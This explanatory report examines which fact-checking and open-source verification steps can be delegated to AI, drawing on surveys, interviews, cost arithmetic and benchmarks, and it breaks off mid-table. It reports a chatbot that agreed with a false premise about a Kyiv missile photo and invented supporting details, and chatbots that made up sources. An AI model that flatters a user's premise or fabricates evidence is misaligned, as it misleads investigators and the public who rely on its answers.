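# Which verification tasks can safely be delegated to AI in fact-checking and open-source investigation

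## How investigators verify a claim, and when a step can be handed to AI

Fact-checkers establish whether public claims are true and whether pictures and videos are what people say they are. Some work inside news agencies such as AFP, others in independent organisations such as Full Fact in the UK. Their work overlaps with open-source investigation (OSINT), which uses publicly available material such as posts, videos, satellite images and official records to establish facts. Human rights investigators and prosecutors also use OSINT. Few people do this work. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) cites a census that found 378 active fact-checking projects worldwide, and some countries have only one fact-checker. AI can help with almost every step, but the steps differ a great deal in how much harm an AI mistake does and how easily a person would notice it.

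Researchers divide the work in different ways. Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022), in *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, start from four stages: extract a statement, turn it into questions, find the answers, and reach a verdict. Hrckova and colleagues, who interviewed nine Central European fact-checkers, use five stages, three of which earlier AI research had left out: monitoring the online space, avoiding repeat checks, and distributing the result. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual for investigators from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), has six phases, including the collection and preservation of files, since a video may become evidence in court. The phases form a cycle because a late discovery often sends the investigator back to the start.

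### One video, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a forty-second video spreads on a messaging app. It shows smoke over rooftops, people running and a man shouting. The person who posted it has captioned it as last night's attack on a particular town.

An investigator first has to come across the video. OHCHR distinguishes searching, which starts from a question, from monitoring, which means repeatedly checking a fixed set of accounts, websites and hashtags. One fact-checker whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed monitors lists of notorious sources every morning, and some of these lists contain about 800 social media pages. The investigator then picks out the statements worth checking, which is called claim detection. The video comes with several such statements: that there was an attack, that it hit this town, and that it happened last night.

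No team has time to check every claim, so editors choose which ones to check. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a UK news organisation for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). One editor weighed how far a claim had spread, how much harm it could do, and whether publishing a check would only spread it further. The team also has to decide what the claim means. A fact-checker gave the example of an author who wrote that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. That is true if it means some vaccinated people still infect others, and false if it means vaccination makes no difference to spread.

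Meanwhile, someone saves a copy of the video, because platforms often remove violent footage. If the copy is meant for use in court, OHCHR asks for at least the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. It also recommends a hash, a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

If nobody on the team speaks the man's language, the next step is translation. Although OHCHR classes translation as processing, which comes before analysis, the rest of the investigation depends on it. His shouted words may include a street name or the name of a different town.

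Next, the team looks for an existing fact-check that answers the new claim, a step called claim matching. One of Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees described it as the most cumbersome part of the job, since most such checks come from abroad and are in other languages. A reverse image search can get around the language problem because it searches with an image instead of words and returns earlier appearances of it. According to Full Fact's *Ukraine and beyond*, it often leads to a fact-checker writing in another language who has already verified the clip. Finding an earlier check can save a lot of work. *A Beginner's Guide to Social Media Verification* (2021), by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, describes a Telegram video of French police throwing down their handcuffs, supposedly in protest at Covid-19 lockdowns. The police had been protesting about a ban on chokeholds, and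 Reuters had published a check months before the Telegram post.

If no one has already checked a video, the investigator has to geolocate it. Geolocation means establishing where a picture or video was taken, usually by matching buildings, road junctions or hills against maps, satellite images and street-level photographs. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) describes one case. A post on X showed a crowd of women in niqabs walking past a brick wall, with a caption saying it was in London. A reverse image search led to a TikTok video tagged with an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java, but this only showed that two accounts made conflicting claims. Staff gave ChatGPT stills from a similar compilation of clips and asked for coordinates. The coordinates led to a Google Street View match for one of the other clips, but not for the video in question. Staff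 found the street themselves after hours of comparing satellite images with a wall, an angled entrance and a tiled building with green lintels.

Chronolocation establishes when someone took the picture. Shadows give the time of day, and weather records can rule a date out. Finding an early upload is a faster way to prove that a video is old. Bellingcat traced a video of "panic buyers" at a Dutch Aldi store in the first weeks of the pandemic to a YouTube upload from 2011, which showed a special sale in Kiel, Germany. Failing to find an old upload doesn't prove that a video is new. OHCHR advises investigators to write of the "first copy found online", since an earlier one may have passed through private messages or disappeared.

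Whether the file is authentic is a separate question from its date, though people easily confuse the two. In *Old footage circulates as tensions rise between Thailand and Cambodia*, Devlin of BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, ran a detection tool on screenshots that supposedly showed Thai soldiers planting bombs near the border. The tool found no sign of tampering or AI generation, but the pictures were old. Bellingcat wrote in 2021 that manipulated images were far rarer than old ones taken out of context. That was before today's video generators, but a 2026 checklist from the journalism institute Poynter still lists provenance, date and location first, and reflections, fingers and teeth last.

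Suppose the video in the example is genuine and does show the town. The investigator then looks for supporting evidence from outside the video, such as footage from another angle, satellite images of the damage or a statement from the hospital. OHCHR calls this external corroboration, and warns about circular reporting, in which several outlets seem to confirm a story but all took it from the same post. Practice varies between organisations. Procter and colleagues found that Full Fact generally began with documents, while the news organisation always sought an expert, to protect its reputation for impartiality.

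The verdict is the conclusion of the check, such as true, false, misleading or unproven. If the video shows an attack on the right town two years ago, the caption is false about the date, but the town may still have been attacked last night. Somebody has to explain that distinction to readers. Every organisation that Hrckova and colleagues interviewed has at least one editor discuss a check before it is published. After publication, the team looks for other copies of the video, which may by then have different captions.

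### Errors that show and errors that do not

AI can get any of these steps wrong, and a reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on its form. A false output is an error in the AI's answer that a reviewer can find there, such as coordinates for the wrong street, a mistranslated verb, or a quotation that the source doesn't contain. An omission leaves something out, and nothing in the answer reveals the gap. For example, the search may miss the Reuters check, or the transcript may lack the one sentence in which the man named the town.

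*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for legal work. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up in a database, but has to redo the research to discover that a draft omits the controlling precedent. Automated reviewers also have trouble finding omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and set AI models and two commercial review tools to find them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven that they all missed were deletions. People may do somewhat better with omissions, at least relative to other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either. A physician has some idea of what such a message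 should contain, but someone given a list of search results usually doesn't know what the list should include.

Two measures capture the difference for steps that sort through many items. Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. If 40 of 1,000 posts concern the attack, and a system flags 50 posts, 30 of them relevant, its recall is 75% (30 of 40) and its precision is 60% (30 of 50). The 20 irrelevant posts are false outputs, and a person can discard each at a glance. The ten relevant posts it missed are omissions, and nobody will find them without reading the 950 unflagged posts. Calculating recall requires knowing how many relevant items there are, and nobody knows that for the open web, so in practice the figure comes from a sample that people have read in full. A generated text, such as a draft verdict, has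 no fixed set of items to count.

### Three levels of delegation

In full delegation, an organisation uses the AI's results without reviewing each one, though people audit samples. In reviewed delegation, the AI does the task and a person confirms each result before anyone uses it. In assistance, a person does the task and the AI supplies leads or material. Full Fact's use of ChatGPT was assistance because the staff would have looked for the street anyway, and they double-checked everything the chatbot told them.

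*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model with a similar scale, from manual work to delegation with verification to delegation without it. In the model, a small change in how good the AI is, or in how good the worker is at catching errors, can change the worker's best choice from checking everything to checking nothing.

Audits make full delegation defensible. Lijo (2026) gives a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*. If an investigator checks about 300 items from the same kind of task and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For other error rates, the number of items needed is three divided by the rate.

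### A cost test

Choosing between doing a step by hand and delegating it comes down to a comparison of costs. Delegation pays when

> cost of AI + cost of review + (AI error rate × share of errors review misses × loss per error)

is less than

> cost of human work + (human error rate × loss per error).

Every term has to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work. The loss per error covers everything that results when a mistake gets through, including the correction, the wasted follow-up work, and the harm to anyone the mistake concerns.

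In an invented example, a person needs 30 minutes for a task and gets 3% of cases wrong. The AI gets 10% wrong, but running it and reviewing its answer takes 6 minutes. If review catches 80% of the AI's errors, 2% of cases are still wrong. Delegation is then both faster and more accurate, so the choice doesn't depend on how much harm an error causes.

If review catches only half of the errors, 5% remain, which is two more per hundred cases than the person would have made. Delegation still saves 24 minutes a case, so it is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 24 ÷ 0.02 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of work. An editor only has to judge whether an error is worse than that. The threshold between the two situations is a catch rate of 70%, at which delegation leaves exactly as many errors as the person would.

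The same arithmetic shows when to drop the review. Suppose running the AI takes one of the six minutes and review takes the other five.

| How the step gets done | Minutes per case | Errors left per 100 cases | Cheapest when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 1 | 10 | under 100 minutes |
| Reviewed delegation (review catches half) | 6 | 5 | 100 minutes to 20 hours |
| Human work | 30 | 3 | over 20 hours |

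Lijo calls such a threshold the break-even defect cost. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. The threshold can be much lower with real data. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. The consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in its use finished in 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without it, but only 60% of them got the answer right, against 84.5%. At that rate, the tool saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to correct.

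The formula leaves out the time needed to redo cases in which review catches an error, which Huang and colleagues include. Adding it changes little in the invented example. If review catches half the AI's errors, a person has to redo 5% of cases at 30 minutes each, which adds 1.5 minutes to the average case and lowers the break-even point from 20 hours to just under 19. If the AI were wrong 60% of the time and review caught 80% of the errors, redoing cases would add more than 14 minutes to the average case and eliminate most of the saving.

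### What the test turns on

Handing a step to AI is worthwhile only if reviewing the result takes less effort than doing the work, which is clearly true of some steps. Full Fact's staff spent hours finding the street in Temboro, but comparing a proposed street with the video takes minutes. Where review is slow, it limits the time saved, however good the AI becomes. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. Lijo calculates that a workflow in which the expert reviews every output can therefore be at most about 3.7 times faster than the expert alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a related point about high-consequence tasks: rigorous monitoring can be so expensive that using a human costs less.

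Making each check easier also reduces the number of errors that get through, according to Lijo's model of a well-informed reviewer. In the same model, a more accurate AI mostly makes the work faster, because the reviewer sensibly checks less and about as many errors get through as before. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as a draft containing at most one error that matters. Still, it's a reason to prefer a tool that shows the matching satellite image over a slightly more accurate one that shows nothing.

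A reviewer can check a task without being able to do it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires only that the reviewer can verify the output, and rules out delegating a task at a given level if nobody can. Tasks beyond that point fall under scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Proposed methods, such as AI critics and debates between AIs, use AI to extend human judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), which uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, takes the verification of factual statements as its test case.

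The share of errors that review misses depends heavily on whether the errors are visible in the AI's answer. A reviewer who reads only the answer will miss nearly every omission. If all of the AI's errors in the invented example were omissions, all 10% would remain after review, and the break-even point would drop from 20 hours to under six. The reviewer could find the omissions by repeating the whole search, but that would take as long as the human work, so delegation would save no time.

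The loss per error depends on what happens next, so the same mistake can be trivial or ruinous. Full Fact lost only some time on Street View because of ChatGPT's wrong coordinates. Had the team published them as the location of the video, the error would have reached the public under a fact-checker's name. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and criticality (how serious a failure would be) among the features that should decide whether to delegate a task. Both weigh against delegating a published verdict, because it is hard to reverse and an error in it is serious. A Polish fact-checker told Hrckova and colleagues that people can sue over anything the team writes.

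The loss in the formula should also cover everyone a mistake would harm, including anyone a false verdict accuses. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers weigh their own effort against their own penalty for failure, and some rationally skip checks that their institution would want. A fact-checker on a deadline may be in the same position.

All of this assumes that errors can be counted, as they can when the task is to identify a town or a date, or to translate a sentence. But two careful editors can disagree about whether the video deserves a check without either being mistaken. Tomašev and colleagues treat such subjective tasks separately, and say they typically need a person to specify what is wanted and give feedback as the work goes on.

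## What fact-checkers and open-source investigators hand to AI today

Nearly all fact-checking organisations now use AI. In February 2026, Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) surveyed the organisations that have signed its code of principles. Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) covers the 141 that replied, more than three-quarters of the network. Only 5.1% didn't use AI in 2025, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), making images, video or audio (37.2%), and writing or editing (30.7%). Only 53.3% said they had integrated AI tools into their workflows, so at least a fifth of organisations seem to use AI for research without having made it an official part of the job.

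"Research" could mean anything from asking a chatbot for background before phoning an expert to letting an AI agent collect all the evidence. Interviews give a better idea of what it involves.

### Who the interviewers spoke to

The most recent interviews are in Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts's *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026). The researchers recruited only people who already used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) and interviewed them all in English, according to a companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). Their sample therefore can't show how many fact-checkers avoid AI altogether.

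For *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026), each organisation nominated its own representative, and the interviews took place in mid-2024. Fourteen of the 17 people interviewed for Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén's *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (2024) spoke in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A second round of interviews, on generative AI, followed in the winter of 2023–24. It covered six people and three core questions, and each interview lasted between four and twelve minutes.

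Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University in Finland compared what individual fact-checkers said with the written AI guidelines of 18 organisations. Cazzamatta presented the results at a conference in Dortmund, and Fengler's article *Fact-checking* (2026) describes them. Wolfe and Mitra's *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024) is probably the earliest large study of generative AI in fact-checking.

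| Study | Who took part | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dierickx and colleagues | 17 people at 4 Nordic organisations | 2022 and winter 2023–24 |
| Wolfe and Mitra | 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents | Published 2024 |
| Cuartielles | 20 people at 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece | May–July 2024 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 29 people at 28 organisations operating in 41 countries | May–September 2025 |
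| Cazzamatta, in Fengler | Fact-checkers, plus the guidelines of 18 organisations | Reported June 2026 |
| Poynter | 141 organisations in 71 countries | February 2026, about 2025 |

Wolfe and Mitra's participants envisioned using generative AI for tasks such as quality assurance in editing and trend analysis in investigations. By 2025, some organisations in Bozkurt and colleagues' study had built their own systems, including chatbots that check claims for the public. Wolfe and Mitra also heard concerns about opaque models, scarce resources and unsettled policy. Of these, only policy has clearly progressed. The share of IFCN organisations with formal AI guidelines rose from 32% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025.

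### What they hand over

The Mediterranean organisations used AI most for monitoring. Newtral, in Spain, has a tool called ClaimHunter that picks out factual claims by politicians on X, and another that does the same for speeches. Both send candidate claims to staff, who decide whether to investigate. Newtral told Cuartielles that AI had cut the time it spends detecting claims by about 72%, but this figure does not measure how many claims the tools miss.

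Several organisations, including AFP and Spain's Maldita.es, run WhatsApp chatbots that match a user's question to a fact-check they have already published. A person wrote the answer, so the bot can go wrong only by sending the wrong fact-check or failing to find the right one. A chatbot that composes its own answers with a language model is riskier. Nobody can confirm every reply before the user reads it, so the organisation has almost fully delegated the task, even if it thinks of AI as an assistant.

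Fact-checkers and open-source investigators routinely delegate transcription and translation to AI. Researchers who study fact-checkers do too. Cuartielles had software transcribe the interviews and reviewed each transcript by hand, and Bozkurt and colleagues checked their automatic transcripts against the recordings. Both are examples of reviewed delegation, one of the three levels of delegation.

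Fact-checkers also use AI to read documents and gather background. In 2024, FactReview, in Greece, used three chatbots, each for texts of a different length. Its director called them "backstage assistants" that provide context before verification starts. Dierickx and colleagues interviewed Norwegian fact-checkers and found that some used ChatGPT to help them write code and chart large datasets, and some used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find sources. By 2025, Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees listed evidence gathering as a use of AI, alongside transcription and summaries.

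Another Greek organisation, Check4Facts, reverses the usual order. Its staff verify a claim conventionally and then run a machine-learning tool over the finished text, which sometimes turns up sources they hadn't considered. Even an unreliable tool can be useful at this stage, because a bad suggestion takes only a minute to read.

At the end of the process, fact-checkers use AI to shorten headlines, suggest search keywords and adapt fact-checks for different platforms. Cazzamatta found that they also use it to send corrections to people who have already seen the false claim.

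### What they refuse

The fact-checkers in all these studies want people to keep control of the verdict. "AI alone should not decide what is true or false," one from southern Asia told Bozkurt and colleagues. At the time of the Nordic interviews, the Danish organisation, TjekDet, also barred generative AI from gathering evidence. Its staff mainly used ChatGPT to translate long emails and polish their writing. Some experiments outside these organisations are bolder. For example, the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield has let a fact-checking agent work unattended.

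The 18 written guidelines that Cazzamatta examined call for human oversight, accountability and openness about AI use, and many prohibit the automated production of content. Cazzamatta found no fundamental discrepancy between the guidelines and what fact-checkers said in interviews. This agreement is good evidence of a shared professional norm, though it doesn't show whether the reasons for the norm are sound. It is weaker evidence of what fact-checkers do in practice, since both the guidelines and the interviews are statements by the organisations and their staff.

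Even within one study, an organisation's description of its AI use can differ from its practice. Newtral and VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking service of Spain's public broadcaster, told Cuartielles that they used AI only for gathering and monitoring. But Cuartielles's list of tools by organisation also shows VerificaRTVE using AI for transcription and translation in the production phase, and Newtral distributing fact-checks through its chatbot. These exceptions are harmless, and the two organisations may only have meant that they don't use AI to judge what is true, but a reader who took their statements literally would misunderstand how they use it.

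Disclosure to readers is less consistent than the guidelines suggest. Of the 130 organisations that answered Poynter's question on disclosure, 40% tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, and 51.5% said the question didn't apply to them. Since almost all organisations use AI, many in the second group presumably don't count research or translation as significant uses.

Bozkurt and colleagues also asked about Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers add context to misleading posts, and about X's plan to let AI write some of the notes. Many interviewees thought AI could help draft notes but shouldn't publish them without human oversight. The researchers used these views to build a model for dividing the work, in which AI first classifies each post and determines whether volunteers or professional fact-checkers look at it. People review the text of the notes,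 but errors in AI's sorting are much harder to see than errors in a note. If AI sends a dangerous claim to volunteers, they can pass it to the professionals only if they recognise that it is dangerous.

### The problems they name

Nearly every study reports invented content. Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees had encountered made-up sources and citations, as well as fluent but misleading answers. Fact-checkers can catch most of these errors, but doing so takes time. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that "we will create a lot of additional work for ourselves" by having to go through an AI's answer and check all its sources. This work is the cost of review in the cost test, and for some tasks it may take up all the time the AI saves.

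Another complaint is that nobody can trace where a chatbot's answer came from. The IFCN's code requires members to document their fact-checks so that others can replicate them, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS give an example in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. When they asked Google's Gemini a neutral question about a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, it identified the photo correctly. When they said they had read that the photo came from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, it agreed and invented supporting details.

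How much this matters depends on what the investigator does with the answer. If the chatbot's opinion is the evidence, nobody can replicate the finding. But if the chatbot only suggests a street, and the investigator then matches the buildings against satellite images, anyone can repeat the match, even though the chatbot might give a different answer tomorrow. In the WITNESS article, the open-source investigator Tal Hagin similarly distinguishes between using a language model as an advanced search machine and using it to generate proof.

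Over a third of IFCN organisations (36.5%) complained of poor support for languages other than English. The problem goes beyond vocabulary. A fact-checker whose organisation works in several regions of Africa told Bozkurt and colleagues that platforms' AI systems are programmed in one part of the world and then misinterpret questions from elsewhere. The French team 20 Minutes Fake Off made much the same point to Cuartielles, so the problem affects even a large European language.

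Cost was a barrier for 48.9% of the organisations. Most are small: 61.7% have ten or fewer full-time staff, and about three-quarters had a 2025 budget below $500,000. Only seven of the 19 Mediterranean organisations had built their own AI tools, and FactReview suspended work on a chatbot because the money ran out. Building tools has become easier, however. Newtral's chief technology officer told a conference covered by Poynter (2024) that making a claim detector required a data scientist in 2022, but that by 2024 anyone could make one by writing a prompt for ChatGPT.

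The company behind a commercial chatbot may also store whatever an investigator uploads, including footage that could put a witness at risk. An organisation can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. Wolfe and Mitra found in *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work* that fact-checkers liked open models for their privacy and autonomy, but that using them was still largely an aspiration.

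### What interviews leave out

None of these complaints comes with an error rate. A fact-checker who has caught an AI inventing sources knows that it happens but not how often, because measuring that would take a set of cases with known answers. People also report only the errors they notice, and they tend not to notice when a monitoring tool overlooks a claim or a summary leaves out the paragraph that mattered. Most of the problems above are therefore false outputs, as we would expect whether omissions were rare or very common.

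Interviewees may also describe how their work is supposed to be done rather than how they do it. Cuartielles prints interviewees' names and job titles, and the director of a fact-checking service is unlikely to admit on the record that the team sometimes publishes AI text without reading it closely. Bozkurt and colleagues kept their participants anonymous, which makes embarrassing admissions easier but doesn't reveal habits that people don't notice in themselves. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review that draws on 209 records, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editorial judgement moves from journalists to language models without anyone adopting a policy that it should. They attribute this to tools that sit inside the daily workflow, write in the newsroom's own voice, and benefit from people's tendency to trust a machine's output. If they are right, staff could sincerely describe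 limits on their use of AI that they no longer follow.

A few researchers have observed people at work, which should reveal more. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) reports an ethnographic study, begun in 2022, of 35 fact-checkers and editors at a major European institution. *Fact-Checking Automation* combines online ethnography with interviews at Full Fact and at the Duke Reporters' Lab in the United States, and finds that approaches and results varied widely between newsrooms. An average across organisations may therefore not describe any of them well.

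Another difficulty is that even the newest of these interviews are more than a year old. The Finnish fact-checker who said in early 2024 "I'm a better writer than the generative AI" was judging tools that nobody would choose today. So was FactReview when it assigned short texts to ChatGPT-4 and very long ones to Gemini Pro 1.5. Statements about norms probably remain accurate for longer than statements about quality, because a rule that a person must sign off the verdict doesn't depend on which model the team uses.

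### Open-source investigators

There are few interviews with open-source investigation teams about AI. One of the closest studies, *OSINT Clinic* (2024), followed six students over an academic year as they helped design ways to use generative AI in open-source work. The students assessed the cyber vulnerabilities of small businesses, a task that has little in common with verifying footage of an attack.

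*AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*, a short survey published in May 2026 by BECID, a Baltic centre that works against disinformation, found that journalists used AI tools mainly for text: analysing documents, transcribing, translating, editing and background research. They used what the survey calls OSINT tools for reverse image search and geolocation. Many of these tools also contain AI, so the two categories overlap. AFP's video-verification plugin InVID has used a neural network to extract key frames since 2017, and its editorial manager told Cuartielles that people were unaware of this at the time. Surveys of "AI use" may therefore miss some of the oldest and most accepted uses.

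According to investigators' accounts in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* (2025), a series on an international law blog, newsrooms and human rights groups have hired data-processing specialists, and computer-assisted methods have become a staple of open-source work over the past ten years, especially the last five. The blog's *Symposium on Visual Investigations* (2026) describes how one team, VSIN, uses AI to search a large archive of protest videos. Gemini describes each 30-second clip in writing, so a researcher can search for "train tracks" or "pink shirt" and get timestamps from across the archive. VSIN can also have the AI answer a list of questions about a video. If people in uniform appear, for example, the follow-up questions cover what they did and whether they used weapons.

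A wrong timestamp is easy to catch, because the researcher plays the clip and sees no pink shirt. A wrong "no" to the question about uniforms is more serious, because the AI then skips the question about weapons and the video drops out of that part of the analysis without anyone having watched it. A team could estimate how often this happens by having people watch a random sample of the videos marked "no".

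Published research gives fact-checkers and open-source investigators little guidance. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, sorted 74 studies by stage of work and found plenty on collecting and analysing material, but much less on verification, reporting and supporting decisions. More than twenty of the studies name invented content as a concern, yet only one measured how often an open-source intelligence system produced it across the whole process. That system, which retrieves documents and answers from them, had a rate of 4%, but Palmieri and colleagues describe the test conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce.

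The review leans heavily towards cybersecurity, and experts chose its studies using their own judgment, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. The gap in measurement is large enough that this probably doesn't change the overall finding. The reviewed studies also show why the choice of test matters. On a multiple-choice cybersecurity exam, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 91.25%, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. When other researchers tested language models on an analyst's actual workflow of sorting reports, searching for context and writing up the result, none did acceptably well on the complex parts.

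Palmieri and colleagues conclude that AI should support collection and triage while analysts keep responsibility for verification and reporting. This is a reasonable precaution. But although many papers use AI for collection and few study its use in verification, those counts don't show how well it does either task. Omissions also do the most damage during collection, because every later step works only with what the search found.

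### "Language tasks" and "knowledge tasks"

In June 2024, at a Sarajevo conference covered by Poynter, Nikita Roy, a fellow of the International Center for Journalists, advised fact-checkers as a rule of thumb to use generative AI for "language tasks" but not for "knowledge tasks". Roy's examples of language tasks were translating a story, drafting a headline, summarising PDFs and extracting information from videos. Knowledge tasks, such as answering the sort of question people put to Google, rely on the model's training data for the answer.

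The rule is sensible because a reviewer can check the output of a language task against the material the person supplied, but has nothing to compare with an answer from a model's memory. The Danish team's policy, which allows AI to work on emails and prose but not to gather evidence, fits the rule almost exactly.

Having the original helps reviewers only if they can use it. If nobody on the team speaks the language, the original text doesn't help them review a translation, and a reviewer who hasn't read a 400-page report can't tell what its summary leaves out. Naming the street in a photograph takes a great deal of knowledge, but a person with a map can check the answer in minutes.

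The distinction has also become harder to apply, because a chatbot that searches the web or a database no longer depends only on its training data. Rakesh Dubbudu, who runs the Indian fact-checking company Factly, told the conference that restricting a model to a database of government press releases had largely stopped it from inventing content. That helps only when the database contains the answer. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, went through the organisation's past fact-checks and found that the vast majority involved "brand new information", which staff had to get by consulting experts and comparing sources.

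Fact-checkers don't seem to have followed the rule, since research is now their most common use of AI. If the rule is right, AI can safely transcribe and translate what the man shouts in the forty-second video of the attack, but it can't be trusted to name the street he is standing in or to find out what happened there.

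## Monitoring for claims and matching them to earlier fact-checks

Nobody can verify the forty-second video of the attack until someone notices it, or notices a newspaper or politician repeating its caption. Noticing either is hard because there is so much to read. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) reports that the organisation's monitoring tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. At five seconds a sentence, 58 people would need eight hours to read them all.

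Full Fact began using machine learning in 2016 and now licenses its tools to others. According to its annual review, 29 organisations in 14 countries used them in 2025. Full Fact has replaced several components, but the basic sequence of steps has stayed much the same.

### From a broadcast to a ranked list

The system first collects material from sources each user chooses, such as news sites, television, radio, podcasts, social media and the official record of Parliament. Software transcribes anything spoken, including live debates, and any transcription errors carry over into later steps. The system then splits the text into sentences and handles each one separately.

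Next, a classifier labels each sentence by the type of claim it makes. Full Fact built it by further training BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences that people had labelled. The types include claims about quantities ("GDP has risen by x%"), claims about cause and effect, and predictions, which the classifier discards because nobody can verify them. This step cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Another classifier, trained on 10,000 labelled articles, sorts articles into 17 topics such as health and education.

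The system then scores the remaining claims for check-worthiness, or how likely they are to be worth a fact-checker's time. Generative AI has done this scoring since May 2025, according to the newsletter News Machines. Keyword lists pick out claims on subjects such as energy policy or asylum, and a model assesses whether each claim affects many people and is specific and measurable. Users can also turn on a harm score, which is based on how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it (Nyariki, 2025, *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*).

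Finally, the system groups related claims and gives journalists a ranked list under topic headings each morning. Without grouping, a single minister's remark quoted by thirty outlets could fill the list. Each entry links to the original clip or post, so a journalist can see the claim in context before deciding whether to pursue it. Full Fact says one such list alerted a fact-checker to a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. The study's author corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which also published a correction.

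The ranking has to be severe. Full Fact published about 643 fact-checks in the whole of 2025, fewer than two a day.

### What the tests of claim detection measure

The best-known public tests come from CheckThat!, an annual competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, describe judging check-worthiness (whether a claim is worth fact-checking) as the first step in verification and note that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance. Yet the competition last included a check-worthiness task in 2024. The 2026 tasks were finding the scientific paper behind a post, checking numerical claims and writing fact-checking articles.

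The 2025 competition did test some related skills, including telling subjective sentences from objective ones in news articles. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. The best systems scored 0.85 in German, 0.81 in English, 0.69 in Arabic and 0.51 in Greek, for which they had no training data. The Greek score is barely better than the 0.45 a program would have scored by calling every sentence objective, since 236 of the 284 Greek sentences were objective.

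Another 2025 task was to rewrite a rambling social media post as one clear claim. The best scores were 0.46 in English and 0.13 in Korean on METEOR, which compares a system's wording with a reference written by a person. These figures are hard to interpret because a good rewrite in different words can get a low score. Still, systems clearly did worse in languages without training data than in most of the others.

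*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Scientific Web Discourse* (Hafid, Kartal and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a claim-detection task. Systems had to detect whether a post on X contained a scientifically checkable claim (such as "65% of cats born with blue eyes are deaf"), referred to a study, or mentioned research in some other way. The best system achieved a macro-F1 of 0.80, against 0.77 for the organisers' baseline. With only 240 test posts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

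Half of those 240 posts contained a scientific claim, which makes monitoring look easier than it is. Suppose a system catches 90% of the claims worth checking and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. If half the test items are worth checking, its precision, the share of flagged items that are worth checking, is 90%. But if only 1,000 sentences in 100,000 are worth checking, the system correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,900, so its precision falls to about 8%. To reach 50%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a hundred of the other sentences.

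### The claims nobody sees

Suppose a system does reach 50% precision on that stream of 100,000 sentences, and still has a recall of 90%. A day's results would look like this:

| | Worth checking | Not worth checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,100 | 98,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

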